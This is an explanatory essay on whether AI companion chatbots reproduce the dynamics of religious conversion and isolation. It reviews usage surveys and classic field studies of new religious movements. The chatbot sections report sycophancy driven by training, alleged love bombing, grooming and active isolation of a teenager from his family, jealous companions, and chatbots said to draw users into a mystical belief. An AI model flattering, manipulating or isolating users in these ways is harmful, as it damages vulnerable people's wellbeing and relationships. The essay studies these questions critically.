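# Whether AI companions reproduce the social dynamics of conversion and isolation

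## Companion chatbots, conversion and the question that links them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI program that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Conversion, in the sociology of religion, means replacing one ordered view of the world with another and changing how one sees oneself to match. In the mid-2020s, parents, lawyers, journalists and a few academics began to compare chatbots to the recruiters of tightly knit religious groups. According to the comparison, a lonely person finds someone warm and attentive, talks with them every day, drifts away from family and friends, and ends up with new beliefs and a new sense of who they are. Sociologists have observed people joining unfamiliar religions since the 1960s, and their findings help show how much of the comparison holds.

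### What a companion chatbot is and how it keeps a relationship going

Companies sell some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, expressly as companions. Many people use general assistants the same way, and *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) lists ChatGPT and Claude beside the purpose-built apps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "AI companions" for chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users", but also cites research on people who formed a relationship with a work tool without meaning to. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT, in May 2024, users remarked on its flirtatious manner on the first day, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. So it makes more sense to define a companion by how people use it than by its marketing.

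A language model takes in text and generates a likely continuation. By itself, it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers add the features that make thousands of separate continuations seem to come from one acquaintance.

One part is the persona, a standing set of instructions that gives the program a name, a temperament and often a backstory. In Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author note that many apps let users choose everything from the voice to whether the character flirts. Memory matters as much as persona. The software saves details from earlier talks and adds them to each new message sent to the model, so a reply can mention the user's sister by name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) reports that developers of companions typically store birthdays and relatives' names to build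 rapport. It also cites a two-month study in which children found companion robots more engaging when they had persistent memory.

A companion chatbot is also available at any hour, and it answers the twelfth retelling of a grievance as readily as the first. In the interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that occasionally sent unprompted messages, and others whose messages expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly sought reassurance that she loved him.

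The last factor is training, in which developers show people alternative replies, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more of that kind. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so this method can push a model towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) illustrates where this could lead, using 300 conversations between chatbots and simulated users and scoring the paranoia in each message. Paranoia in a chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (a coefficient of 0.37), and paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next one (0.45). Because the users were simulated, the result shows a possible feedback loop but not how often real users enter one.

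### How many people use them

Most people who use chatbots do not use them for company. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and one in ten turned to them for emotional support or advice. Four percent used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Adults under 30 were twice as likely as adults overall to turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Frances and his co-author give a much higher figure for companions, 16% of adults, from a July 2025 poll. The two polls were run by different pollsters with different questionnaires,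 so the gap is poor evidence that use has fallen.

Figures for teenagers vary even more, plainly because surveys ask different questions. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from the US children's media organization Common Sense Media, reports that 72% of teenagers surveyed in 2025 had used a companion at least once. According to a presentation by the organization's Michael Robb, the questionnaire described companions as something teenagers could use to "chat about your day", talk through feelings or role-play with fictional characters. It excluded homework helpers, but a single casual chat could still count. Pew Research Center asked Americans aged 13 to 17 a narrower question that autumn, and its *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation.

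The most informative recent numbers are about specific things people do with AI. In March 2026 the pollster SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or a little under a third of all children that age. Only 13% of AI users did so at least weekly. Of all the children, 56% said they would go first to a trusted adult with such a problem, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot.

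Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was middling.

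### Conversion and new religious movements

By the sociologists' definition, someone who joins a commune, takes a new name and comes to see their whole earlier life as preparation for it has converted, but a lapsed Catholic who starts going to Mass again has not. Much religious change is less drastic than conversion. Alternation is the sociologists' term for a milder change of outlook or identity that builds on what a person already believed, as when a Methodist marries a Baptist and changes churches.

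Much of the research on conversion comes from studies of new religious movements, the scholarly term for recently founded religious groups, usually outside their society's main religious tradition. Scholars estimate that there are tens of thousands, most with a handful of members and a few with more than a million. Many are commonly called "cults", a word scholars mostly avoid because it has no agreed definition and has long been used to attack groups. Christian organizations have applied it since the 1940s to groups whose doctrine they rejected, and secular campaigners have applied it since the 1970s to groups they accused of coercion. A researcher who uses the word therefore partly prejudges whether a group's members joined freely.

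Field researchers who spent time inside such groups found that people tended to form an affective bond first, meaning a positive emotional tie to a particular member, and to take up the beliefs later. The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark built that observation into a seven-condition model of conversion in 1965. Besides the affective bond, two of their conditions matter for chatbots. Intensive interaction is daily or hourly contact that turns tentative agreement into full commitment. Neutralization of outside ties is the loss, weakening or silencing of relationships with people outside the group, so that those people no longer hold back the new commitment. For example, a brother who thinks the group is nonsense can slow the conversion only if he is still around and still hears about it.

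Exit cost is what a person would lose by leaving a group or a relationship, and it rises as friends, housing or a sense of purpose come to depend on staying. Chatbot users can face similar losses. Frances and his co-author write that when Character.AI restricted access for users under 18, young people filled forums with posts grieving the loss of the only "person" who listened to them.

### Who made the comparison, and what they meant

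Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long exchanges with characters on Character.AI. Garcia was among the parents who testified at a US Senate hearing in September 2025 (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). In Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*, she describes reading hundreds of her son's messages and recognizing "love bombing" and gaslighting. Critics of new religious movements popularized the term "love bombing" to describe members showering a newcomer with affection until refusal feels like betrayal. People now use it just as often of abusive partners, and Garcia herself described the messages as the sexual grooming of a child. Her comparison is about a technique of seduction and doesn't involve religious belief.

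Lawyers have stressed users' separation from their families. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told the same hearing that she was the second person in the United States to bring a product liability suit against an AI company over harm to a child. Her complaint alleged "active isolation" and claimed that a chatbot had "convinced him that his family did not love him" (Michigan Public, 2024). Later suits against Character.AI and OpenAI also allege isolation, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026).

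Commentators on chatbots and conversion usually have belief in mind. The podcast Behind the Bastards titled a May 2026 episode *How AI Chatbots Became Cult Leaders*, and on the Californian public broadcaster KQED the journalist Morgan Sung compared people who had lost touch with reality in spiritual conversations with chatbots to the prophets and cult leaders of the past. The case that best fits this religious reading is "spiralism", the AI researcher Adele Lopez's name for a pattern across thousands of conversations in which users described contact with a mystical force called the Spiral and a duty to spread the word. Relaying a report in The Verge, Brinsa (2026) writes in *A Religion With No Church* that, according to Lopez, the chatbots recruited these users. Brinsa adds that many of the believers' accounts drew little or no response, which counts against the religious reading because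 it means the believers had joined something with few other members.

Academics have been more inclined to point out the differences. The philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a user and a chatbot can "hallucinate" together, building up a false belief as they talk. She thinks people are more vulnerable to this than to joining a cult, according to Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis*. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) uses a different analogy, the jealous partner in a toxic relationship, for a companion that sends anxious messages and reacts badly to any mention of friends.

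### Three claims inside the comparison

People who say that AI companions work like cults may mean that users become attached to the companion, become isolated from other people, or change their identity. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The claim about bonds is the easiest to accept, at least in a weak form. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reported on a review of 12 studies which found that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence does not show psychological attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioral addiction. An affective bond requires neither. Emotional dependence is more than a bond, because the person needs the chatbot to feel well and is distressed when it is unavailable. Researchers measure this dependence with questionnaires, and ordinary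 usage polls are a poor substitute. In the Common Sense Media survey, 42% of children who used AI daily said a month without it would be hard, but many of them use it for homework.

Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 80% of companion users in the 2025 survey of American teenagers said they spent more time with real friends than with the chatbot. This is reassuring about the time teenagers give to outside ties, but it is weaker evidence about neutralization, because a friendship can continue without acting as a check. A teenager who sees the same friends every day but never mentions the chatbot doesn't hear what they think of it. The chatbot is easy to keep secret because the whole relationship takes place on a phone.

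The claim about identity is the most demanding, and only it justifies the word "conversion". Someone who enjoys a nightly chat with a Replika character has not changed their view of the world, but the spiralists, with their mission, may have. Whether they converted also depends on what they believed beforehand, since a person already drawn to mysticism who adds the Spiral to it looks more like a case of alternation.

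Attachment to a chatbot, social isolation and a change of belief might not occur together. A widower could grow fond of a chatbot and still play cards with friends every Thursday. A student could let friendships lapse in favor of a chatbot without changing any opinions. Someone could adopt a new faith through conversations with a chatbot, then find many fellow believers online and become less isolated than before.

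### Displacement and selection

People try to settle the isolation claim with correlations more often than the other two claims, and loneliness does correlate with AI use. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, against 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people with AI companions.

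The two competing explanations are displacement and selection. Displacement means that a chatbot causes its users to shift time or emotional investment away from people and toward the chatbot. Selection means that people who are already lonely or isolated are the ones who take up chatbots or come to use them more.

The survey cannot show whether displacement or selection explains the difference, because its figures fit both. In an imaginary group of 200 children, 100 who use AI daily and 100 who rarely or never do, the rates above would give 54 lonely children in the daily group and 33 in the other. Under displacement, each group could have begun with 33 lonely children, and daily use made another 21 lonely. Under selection, nobody's loneliness changed, but the 87 lonely children took up daily use more often (54 of 87, or 62%) than the rest did (46 of 113, or 41%). The figures also fit a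 chatbot that reduces loneliness. If 70 of the daily users had been lonely beforehand and the chatbot relieved 16 of them, 54 would remain lonely, which is still more than in the other group.

A third factor could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A child who has just moved to a new town, for example, has fewer friends and less to do in the evenings. Gallup's researchers found that young people with no friends, in person or online, were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. The link held after they controlled for country, age, gender and the quality of young people's relationships with their parents. Lacking such an adult could plausibly lead someone to use a chatbot as well.

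There are hints of selection in the American data. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 48% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, against 31% of those who found it easy. But using AI might also have made it harder to make friends. Both can happen to the same person, who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness and then lets it replace the company they had left. Gallup's researchers wrote that their findings cannot determine the direction of causation, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same caution about observational research on companions generally.

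In June 2026, 39% of American adults told Pew that chatbots do more harm than good to people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Yet in Pew's February survey, few adults said that chatbots had helped or hurt their own relationships.

This is an old puzzle in the study of conversion. A recruit with no close family ties may have lost them because of the group, or may have joined because there was nobody at home to object. To tell which, researchers have to know what the person's relationships were like before the first meeting. With chatbots, they can also assign people to a companion at random, which would be unethical with a religious movement.

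## Field studies of how people join new religious movements

John Lofland and Rodney Stark were graduate students when they set out to learn why people convert. They decided that library research would not tell them and that they had to watch conversion happen, as Stark recalled in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*. They chose the tiny American following of a Korean messiah, Sun Myung Moon, which later became famous as the Unification Church. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) disguised the group as the "Divine Precepts" and changed the members' names.

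The group's missionary, called Miss Lee in the study, had taught social welfare at a women's college in Seoul. She reached a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. Two women left their husbands and children for the group. Local clergymen and much of the town turned against it, and at the end of 1960 it moved to a larger city. Converts there shared houses and flats, worked menial jobs, paid their wages into a common fund and spent their free time looking for recruits. They expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967.

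Lofland and Stark observed the group from the inside from early 1962 to mid-1963, and less closely for another year. They also interviewed converts' families and workmates, people who had shown interest without joining, and clergymen, employers and neighbors. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts. They had complete information on 15, and their partial information on the other six fitted the same pattern.

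Deciding who counted was a problem in itself, since anyone can claim to believe. Lofland and Stark separated verbal converts, who professed the beliefs sincerely but took no active part, from total converts, who gave the group their time, energy and money. Their model has seven conditions:

1. The person feels an acute and lasting tension between the life they have and the life they want.
2. They look to religion, and not to psychiatry or politics, to explain their problems.
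3. Conventional churches have disappointed them, and they have become religious seekers.
4. They meet the group at a turning point in their life.
5. They form an affective bond with at least one member, or already have one.
6. Their outside ties are absent or neutralized.
7. They have intensive interaction with members, which only total conversion requires.

Lofland and Stark compared their seven conditions for conversion to a funnel. The group they studied hoped to convert all of America, so every American was a possible recruit, and each condition reduced the number. Lofland and Stark considered each condition necessary and all seven together sufficient. The order could vary, because a condition might exist for years before it mattered. For example, an old friendship began to matter when one of the friends joined the group.

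### Who was available

The tension came mostly from disappointed hopes. Elmer, who was 26, had failed at college twice, dreamed of becoming an inventor and could barely speak above a whisper. His workmate Merwin had just gone bankrupt over a boarding house. Their neighbor Minnie Mae wondered whether she had married too young. Lofland and Stark conceded that many people have worse problems, and claimed only that future converts felt theirs more sharply and for longer than most.

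People usually deal with such problems in other ways, such as getting divorced, drinking, burying themselves in work or seeing a psychiatrist. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide which explained his troubles correctly. The converts had tried one church after another or read widely about the occult. Before joining, they already believed that spirits intervene in the world and that everyone is on earth for a purpose, but few of their other beliefs matched the group's. Each of them also met the group shortly before or after the end of a job, a degree, a life in another town or the years with a small child at home.

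Many people with the same background as the converts got to know members but never joined, so Lofland and Stark looked for the difference in what happened after the first meeting.

### Friends first, doctrine later

Recruits grew attached to members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or plainly odd. Lofland and Stark summarized conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee had converted that way in Korea. She had been bedridden, recovered on meeting the messiah, and felt so alive among his followers that she went to live in his house, although she "could not agree with the message intellectually". She decided only later that it was true. Lester, a graduate student and the most intellectual of the American converts, turned his life over to Miss Lee weeks before he had settled his objections. He told an observer that she kept answering his questions and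 that he was beginning to resolve his objections.

The religion also spread through friendship. Miss Lee first won over Bertha, a young mother who had recently moved to the area. Bertha spent her days with two other housewives, Minnie Mae and Alice, who both followed her into the group. Alice's husband, Merwin, and his coworker Elmer also joined. Miss Lee and Bertha had been strangers, but the other founding members joined through people they already knew. Later recruits who knew nobody in the group often described an instant rapport with a member. This rapport was sometimes obviously sexual, although quite a few such attractions did not lead to conversion.

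### Why so few outsiders objected

Lofland and Stark saw rather little of the group pulling recruits away from worried families, though the term "neutralization" suggests it. Some converts had moved recently and knew almost nobody nearby. More had acquaintances, but none close enough to notice a conversion under way or feel entitled to interfere. One convert, Lester, was well known and appreciated in local religious circles but had no personal friend in any of them, and his relations with his parents and stepparents were strained. Other converts had friends who were also seekers and encouraged them to keep investigating, and some of these friends were not far behind them in converting.

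Only a few converts had a close tie to a conventional outsider, and distance or silence usually kept that outsider from influencing them. A German immigrant in his early thirties was strongly attached to his mother in Germany, but he told her nothing while he was deciding and wrote to her about the group only months after he had accepted it. She then disowned him, too late to affect his decision.

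Converts had a ready answer to objections that did arrive in time. A newly converted soldier in Oklahoma wrote his family a long letter about the movement, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. He called it the deepest hurt he had ever felt. Then he reflected that other members had suffered the same rejection and that he could now understand a little of what Jesus went through, so her objection gave him another reason to believe.

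The outcome was much less certain when someone the recruit loved was physically present and knew what was going on. Lofland and Stark describe a newly married student in his last year at the state university who became close to Lester and Miss Lee and began tentatively arguing for their doctrine. His wife tried to accept it but could not, and she seemed nervous, embarrassed, even ashamed at the group's gatherings. Just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with them. He had chosen his wife even though he still thought the message was probably true, and his belief took months to fade.

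When he left the group, his loyalties changed before his beliefs did, much as other people's had when they joined. This is a single case, however, and his wife had advantages that most relatives lack. She lived with him, had been to the meetings, and knew what the group was asking of him.

Lofland and Stark's condition covers outside ties that are either absent or neutralized, and "absent" better describes most of their converts. This suggests selection, since people without close friends nearby could, in effect, drop out of ordinary society without anyone noticing. But two women left their husbands and children, so some converts did lose existing relationships.

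### Daily contact

A person could accept the doctrine without acting on it. Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer had all professed belief for many months before Miss Lee could turn any of them into active workers. She succeeded after she moved into Alice and Merwin's house along with Elmer, a few dozen yards from Bertha and Minnie Mae. They now saw her every day, became increasingly absorbed in the group's activities, and eventually committed themselves fully.

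The important contact was with total converts, who explained even the smallest events as moves in a war between good and evil spirits, with the new convert in the middle of it. Among people who talked that way all day, a new member could practice the interpretation until it came naturally. Being together also helped when someone's faith slipped. Minnie Mae recalled that if one of them began to waver, the others would carry that person through the "attack of Satan".

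Members gave top priority to getting sympathizers to move into the shared houses, because they knew how much this mattered. The German immigrant's older sister stayed in her own apartment despite 11 months of pressure, some of it subtle and some less so. Within two months of moving in, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. People who accepted the doctrine but stayed away from the core group remained what Lofland and Stark called "partisan spectators".

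The argument is slightly circular, because moving into a communal house is a sign of total commitment as well as a possible cause of it. The sister's case partly answers this objection, since she was still lukewarm when she arrived.

Lofland and Stark warned that a model drawn from so few converts to one minor group might not apply widely. They also thought that other unusual religions would have suited the same people about as well, and that these people joined this one because its members were there, befriended them and kept in close contact.

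### A test among American Buddhists

In the *Conversion* entry of the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the sociologist James T. Richardson calls the Lofland-Stark model the most often cited in the history of research on conversion and recruitment. For years, most researchers who cited it used it to sort their own observations without testing it. Snow and Phillips (1980) tested it in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* on Nichiren Shoshu of America, the American branch of a Japanese Buddhist movement. Members chanted to a sacred scroll for personal benefits and, in the long run, a new civilization. The organization claimed more than 200,000 American adherents and did not ask them to live together.

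David Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert. He went to about three meetings a week, took members' phone calls at all hours and joined them on recruiting trips. Not everyone he met knew he was doing research. Snow and Phillips also drew on interviews with 15 core members and a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, six for each month from 1966 to 1974, except two years whose issues they could not obtain.

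Only 330 of the testimonies contained enough detail to show how the person had joined. Of those people, 270 (82%) had joined through someone they already knew, 190 through friends and 80 through relatives. The same was true of 13 of the 15 core members, while strangers had recruited the other two. From what Snow saw, people whom members approached on the street converted only if they then made a friend in the local group.

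Daily contact mattered here too, even without shared houses. Each newcomer had a "Junior Group Leader", typically the person who had recruited them. The leader visited them at home, helped them chant correctly, coaxed them to meetings and tried to build a warm relationship with them. Members constantly reminded one another that a newcomer who lost touch with this leader was likely to leave.

Snow and Phillips found that converts often got on better with relatives, co-workers and classmates after joining, and they saw two reasons for it. Members believed that people bring about their own circumstances through their past and present actions, so one young woman who had been quarreling with her roommate stopped blaming the roommate and tried to change herself. The movement also wanted everyone to join eventually, so it saw members' families and colleagues as future converts and repeatedly told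 members to look after those relationships.

Snow and Phillips also count the 82% as evidence against the neutralization of outside ties, but their case is weaker on this point. A friend who already belongs to the movement is not an outside tie, and Moon's first American followers had also joined through friends. The figure supports the importance of bonds with members, but it does not show what happened to a convert's other relationships. The accounts of mended relationships are more relevant, but many come from testimonies, and the movement published its newspaper partly to attract recruits.

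Testimonies have a deeper weakness as evidence about life before conversion. Converts recalled about three personal problems each on average, and 69% of the 504 mentioned a lack of meaning, purpose or something similar. These figures alone don't show that tension comes before conversion, because ordinary Americans report problems as well. In a 1957 University of Michigan survey, roughly 41% had experienced marital problems and 75% had had trouble raising their children. Several converts said they had not known they had problems until they started to chant. One man had thought himself a saint and found out shortly afterwards what a "rotten person" he was. Snow and Phillips concluded that converts reinterpret their past in light of their new beliefs, so the tension they remember may be a result of conversion.

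They had similar doubts about turning points. In 72% of the usable testimonies there was a divorce, a lost job or some other event that might qualify, but almost any moment in a life can look like a turning point in retrospect. The converts used the term only for moments inside the movement, such as a convention where the movement's leader waved to one woman. Only 22% had a clearly religious way of dealing with problems before they joined, so most had not been looking to religion for answers.

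Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, sensibly suggest trusting converts' memories of events more than their memories of feelings and motives. By that rule, the recruitment figures are the most reliable part of the testimonies. They may even be too low, because converts telling their story tend to dwell on a search for truth or a revelation and pass over the people who brought them in, as Pitchford, Bader and Stark note in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*.

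### Which groups cut outside ties

Snow and Phillips suspected that the two studies disagreed about outside ties because the groups were different. Moon's followers lived communally and most people thought them peculiar, while the Buddhists lived at home and worked hard to look respectable. A group that claims a member's whole life has to compete with family and friends, and a bad reputation gives members a reason to avoid people who will hold their membership against them.

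Greil and Rudy tested this idea by comparing the ten case studies they knew of that covered every part of the model. The table shows how they classified each group. "Demanding" means that joining involved a sharp break with earlier roles, such as student, employee or family member.

| Group | Stigmatized and demanding | Bonds with members important | Outside ties absent or neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|
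| Unification Church | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hare Krishna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divine Light Mission (an Eastern religion) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christ Communal Organization ("Jesus People") | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A UFO group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Church of the Sun (occult) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crusade House (fundamentalist Christian) | No | Yes | No |
| Levites (a Mormon offshoot) | No | Yes | No |
| Nichiren Shoshu | No | Yes | No |
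| Mormons | No | No | No |

Bonds with members were important in eight of the ten groups, and neither exception is a clear case of conversion. The UFO group discouraged close ties among its followers, but most of them had held similar beliefs for years, and the researchers who studied them saw no drastic change of outlook. The study of Mormons recorded who had joined but provided no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed.

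Greil and Rudy write that intensive interaction was important in essentially all ten cases, though their summary table lists no evidence on the point for the Mormons. They also stretch the idea to include the UFO group, whose followers spent little time together but had to make the group the center of everything they did.

The pattern for outside ties is different. They were absent or neutralized in all five of the groups that were both stigmatized and demanding, but in only one of the five more respectable groups, the Church of the Sun. Its members lived in middle-class families and held middle-class jobs. Nobody there pressed them to give anyone up, but they seem never to have had many close personal ties.

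Greil and Rudy explain the pattern in two ways. First, someone who leaves a job, a university and a family home to serve a group will lose touch with the people they knew there, even if nobody intends it. Second, it is hard to keep beliefs that most people find absurd around old friends who say so, which gives the group a reason to limit contact. The second explanation implies that close ties to family and friends should make conversion easier if they approve of the new faith, as Richardson and Mary Stewart had already proposed. The number of outside ties a recruit has therefore matters less than whether those friends and relatives would object.

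The ten cases cannot show whether stigma or the break with earlier roles matters more, because every group with one also had the other. Communal living seems less essential than Snow and Phillips supposed. Only about a quarter of Divine Light Mission's members lived communally, but Greil and Rudy still classify the members' outside ties as neutralized.

The contrast also depends on some debatable classifications. The researcher who studied Crusade House had called it deviant, but Greil and Rudy thought this "a little over-dramatic" and put it with the respectable groups. If they had accepted his description, they would have had at least one stigmatized group whose converts kept their outside ties. Elsewhere they had to take a researcher's judgment on trust, and the ten sets of researchers had not measured the same things in the same way.

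Greil and Rudy worried most that Lofland and Stark's model concerns individuals, while their own comparison treats each group as a single case. A "yes" in the table implies that everyone in a group went through much the same thing. At Crusade House, only about half of the converts studied had changed their behavior drastically. Some active followers of the UFO group kept doubting what its leaders taught. The Christ Communal Organization is marked "yes" for neutralized ties, and most members' outside relationships did weaken or break for at least a time, but Richardson's team also found parents who were pleased that their child had joined. The table is therefore good evidence of differences between groups but a poor guide to what any particular convert gave up.

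### Friendship as the way in and the reason to stay

In 1980 Stark and another sociologist, William Bainbridge, published figures on how much friendship matters in conversion, some of them from the Mormons. Stark (1998) repeats the main contrast in *The Basis of Mormon Success*. Missionaries' visits to strangers led to a conversion about one time in a thousand, compared with half the time when they met someone by arrangement in the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative.

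Friendship explains only part of this 500-fold difference. Stark points out that a person who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is already interested, while most people who answer the door to a stranger are not. Still, the friend or relative had generally aroused that interest.

*Networks and Religion* (2014) describes written guidance for Mormons on making converts, which told them to avoid or play down religion while forming a friendship and to bring up their own faith only afterwards. Lofland and Stark had observed the same order, with friendship first and doctrine later, but here it was deliberate policy. The Children of God went much further. According to Pitchford and colleagues, the movement required converts to give up their former relationships, and it recruited mainly on the street until members began to form sexual relationships with prospective recruits.

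Everton thinks that recruitment through social ties comes close to being a law of social science, at least for successful religious groups. The pattern also holds for some violent movements. Marc Sageman found that 83% of the global Salafi jihad members he studied had joined through a social tie. The Hare Krishnas were an exception because they required members to sever all outside ties, which left no friends or relatives through whom to recruit.

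Isolation can therefore slow a group's growth. Stark argues that movements which befriend lonely people grow very slowly, because converts with few friends have hardly anyone to recruit, and some lack the social skills to make friends on the group's behalf. Fast-growing movements such as the Mormons need converts who stay in touch with the people they already know. Stark nevertheless kept a version of the core of the 1965 model, in which people convert when their attachments to members outweigh their attachments to everyone else. The Buddhist study suggests an amendment, since a strong tie to an outsider who doesn't object to the conversion should hardly count against it.

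Bonds also affect who leaves. Stark and Bainbridge studied a group that had formed mainly among relatives and expected the world to end very soon. In their figures, quoted by Everton, 14% of the leaders' direct kin left, compared with 25% of members related only to the leaders' kin, such as in-laws, and two-thirds of members with no relatives in the group.

The obvious explanation is that leaders' relatives have more to lose by leaving than members without relatives in the group. A leader's brother who loses his faith may also lose his family. But the leaders' relatives may also have been firmer believers from the start, or have had a better position in the group, and the percentages alone do not distinguish between these explanations. Ties outside the group can have the opposite effect. According to Pitchford and colleagues, members may leave when they form strong new attachments elsewhere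 or repair old ones.

### People who met the same groups and did not join

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who joined. The finding that friends or relatives brought in 82% of a movement's converts does not show how many other friends and relatives of members rejected the movement. To establish that a condition helps cause conversion, researchers have to show that it is less common among people who had the same opportunity to join and declined.

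Lofland and Stark met people who spent time with the group but never joined, and recorded too little about them. Pitchford and two colleagues, one of them Stark, acknowledge that he and Lofland relied on narrative field notes and lacked enough data on these people to test their explanation as thoroughly as they would have liked. Lofland came to regret that his own model had paid more attention to what happened to converts than to what they did. By 1978 he was urging researchers to study "how people go about converting themselves" instead.

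A few researchers compared people who joined with people who did not, and Greil and Rudy summarize their results. Max Heirich studied Catholics who had taken up Pentecostal worship and a matched sample who had not. Many of the Pentecostals reported high levels of tension, but they did not differ significantly from the matched sample. In Britain, Eileen Barker compared converts to the Unification Church with people who had attended one of its workshops and with a control group that had no connection to it. The converts differed from both groups in several attitudes and emotional characteristics, so people's existing traits do seem to affect whether they join, even if tension alone does not explain it.

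Mark Galanter's research, also on a Unification Church workshop, comes closest to testing the conditions that Lofland and Stark stressed. Galanter measured well-being during conversion instead of asking people to recall it years later. People at the workshop scored lower than a matched group of non-members, which suggests that the unhappiness in converts' stories is not all hindsight. Those who joined had a stronger need for close company than those who did not. People who considered joining but decided against it had more affiliations outside the group.

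## How many recruits stay, what holds them and how far identity changes

In 1980 Galanter reported on 104 guests at Unification Church workshops in the United States. He studied everyone who came, before anyone knew who would join, so he could compare people who joined with people who declined. After the first two days 71% left, and 9% of the guests eventually joined.

People who stayed on after the weekend but did not join had more outside affiliations than those who joined. Both groups had sat through the same lectures and received the same attention, so the difference fits the idea that people with somewhere else to belong tend to go back to it. But the groups were small: by Galanter's percentages, about 74 of the 104 left after two days and nine joined, which leaves about 21 who stayed on without joining.

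Galanter also relied on the church's cooperation, which troubled the psychologist Michael Langone, a prominent critic of such groups. Langone's *Research on Destructive Cults* contrasts the almost full cooperation Galanter received with that given to another team, which mailed 100 questionnaires to current members of various groups and got no replies. A church that helps a researcher might well influence what its members write on a form, though it would find it harder to distort a count of who went home.

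### A thousand guests in London

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, made a much larger count. A member of the Unification Church had asked if she would like to study it, but it took about two years before she could do so on her own terms, with independent funding and a full list of British members from which to choose interviewees at random. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) describes interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more and stays of days or weeks in the church's centers.

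Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who signed up for the Unification Church's residential workshops in or near London in 1979. Ninety percent did not join the church, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years.

Other accounts of her research give slightly different figures. Sexton (1984) writes in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a Spectator review of her book, that 10% of guests joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Writers who used her findings to argue against the idea of mind control give 8% after a week and under 4% after two years. The figures are consistent if 10% joined at all and 8% stayed beyond the first week.

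Even these percentages overstate the church's success with the general public, because people who agree to a residential workshop are already curious. BRIN, a British database of religious statistics, lists 1,621 applicants for workshops in Barker's surveys, but members handing out leaflets in the street met many people who never applied.

High turnover also helps explain why the church seemed larger than it was. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners called in, including a campaigner who knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker pointed out that both could be true, since most of them would have left.

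### Whether the church overrode people's choices

These counts mattered because some parents were paying tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to have their adult children kidnapped. A "deprogrammer" would hold a member captive until they renounced the faith. The justification was that the group had brainwashed its members, so they could not be expected to leave on their own.

That explanation gained sympathy after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, in Guyana. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, mentions a survey taken in Washington, DC, two months later. Almost a third of respondents were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families, and one in ten claimed to have heard of a group that the pollsters had made up.

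According to Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, "brainwashing" is a translation from Chinese that Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA employee, was the first to use in the West. They describe an organized program of brainwashing as involving harsh punishment, forced confessions, isolation, hard labor and intense study of doctrine. The Unification Church did not imprison its workshop guests, so people who applied the word to the church needed to explain how its workshops could have a similar effect without force.

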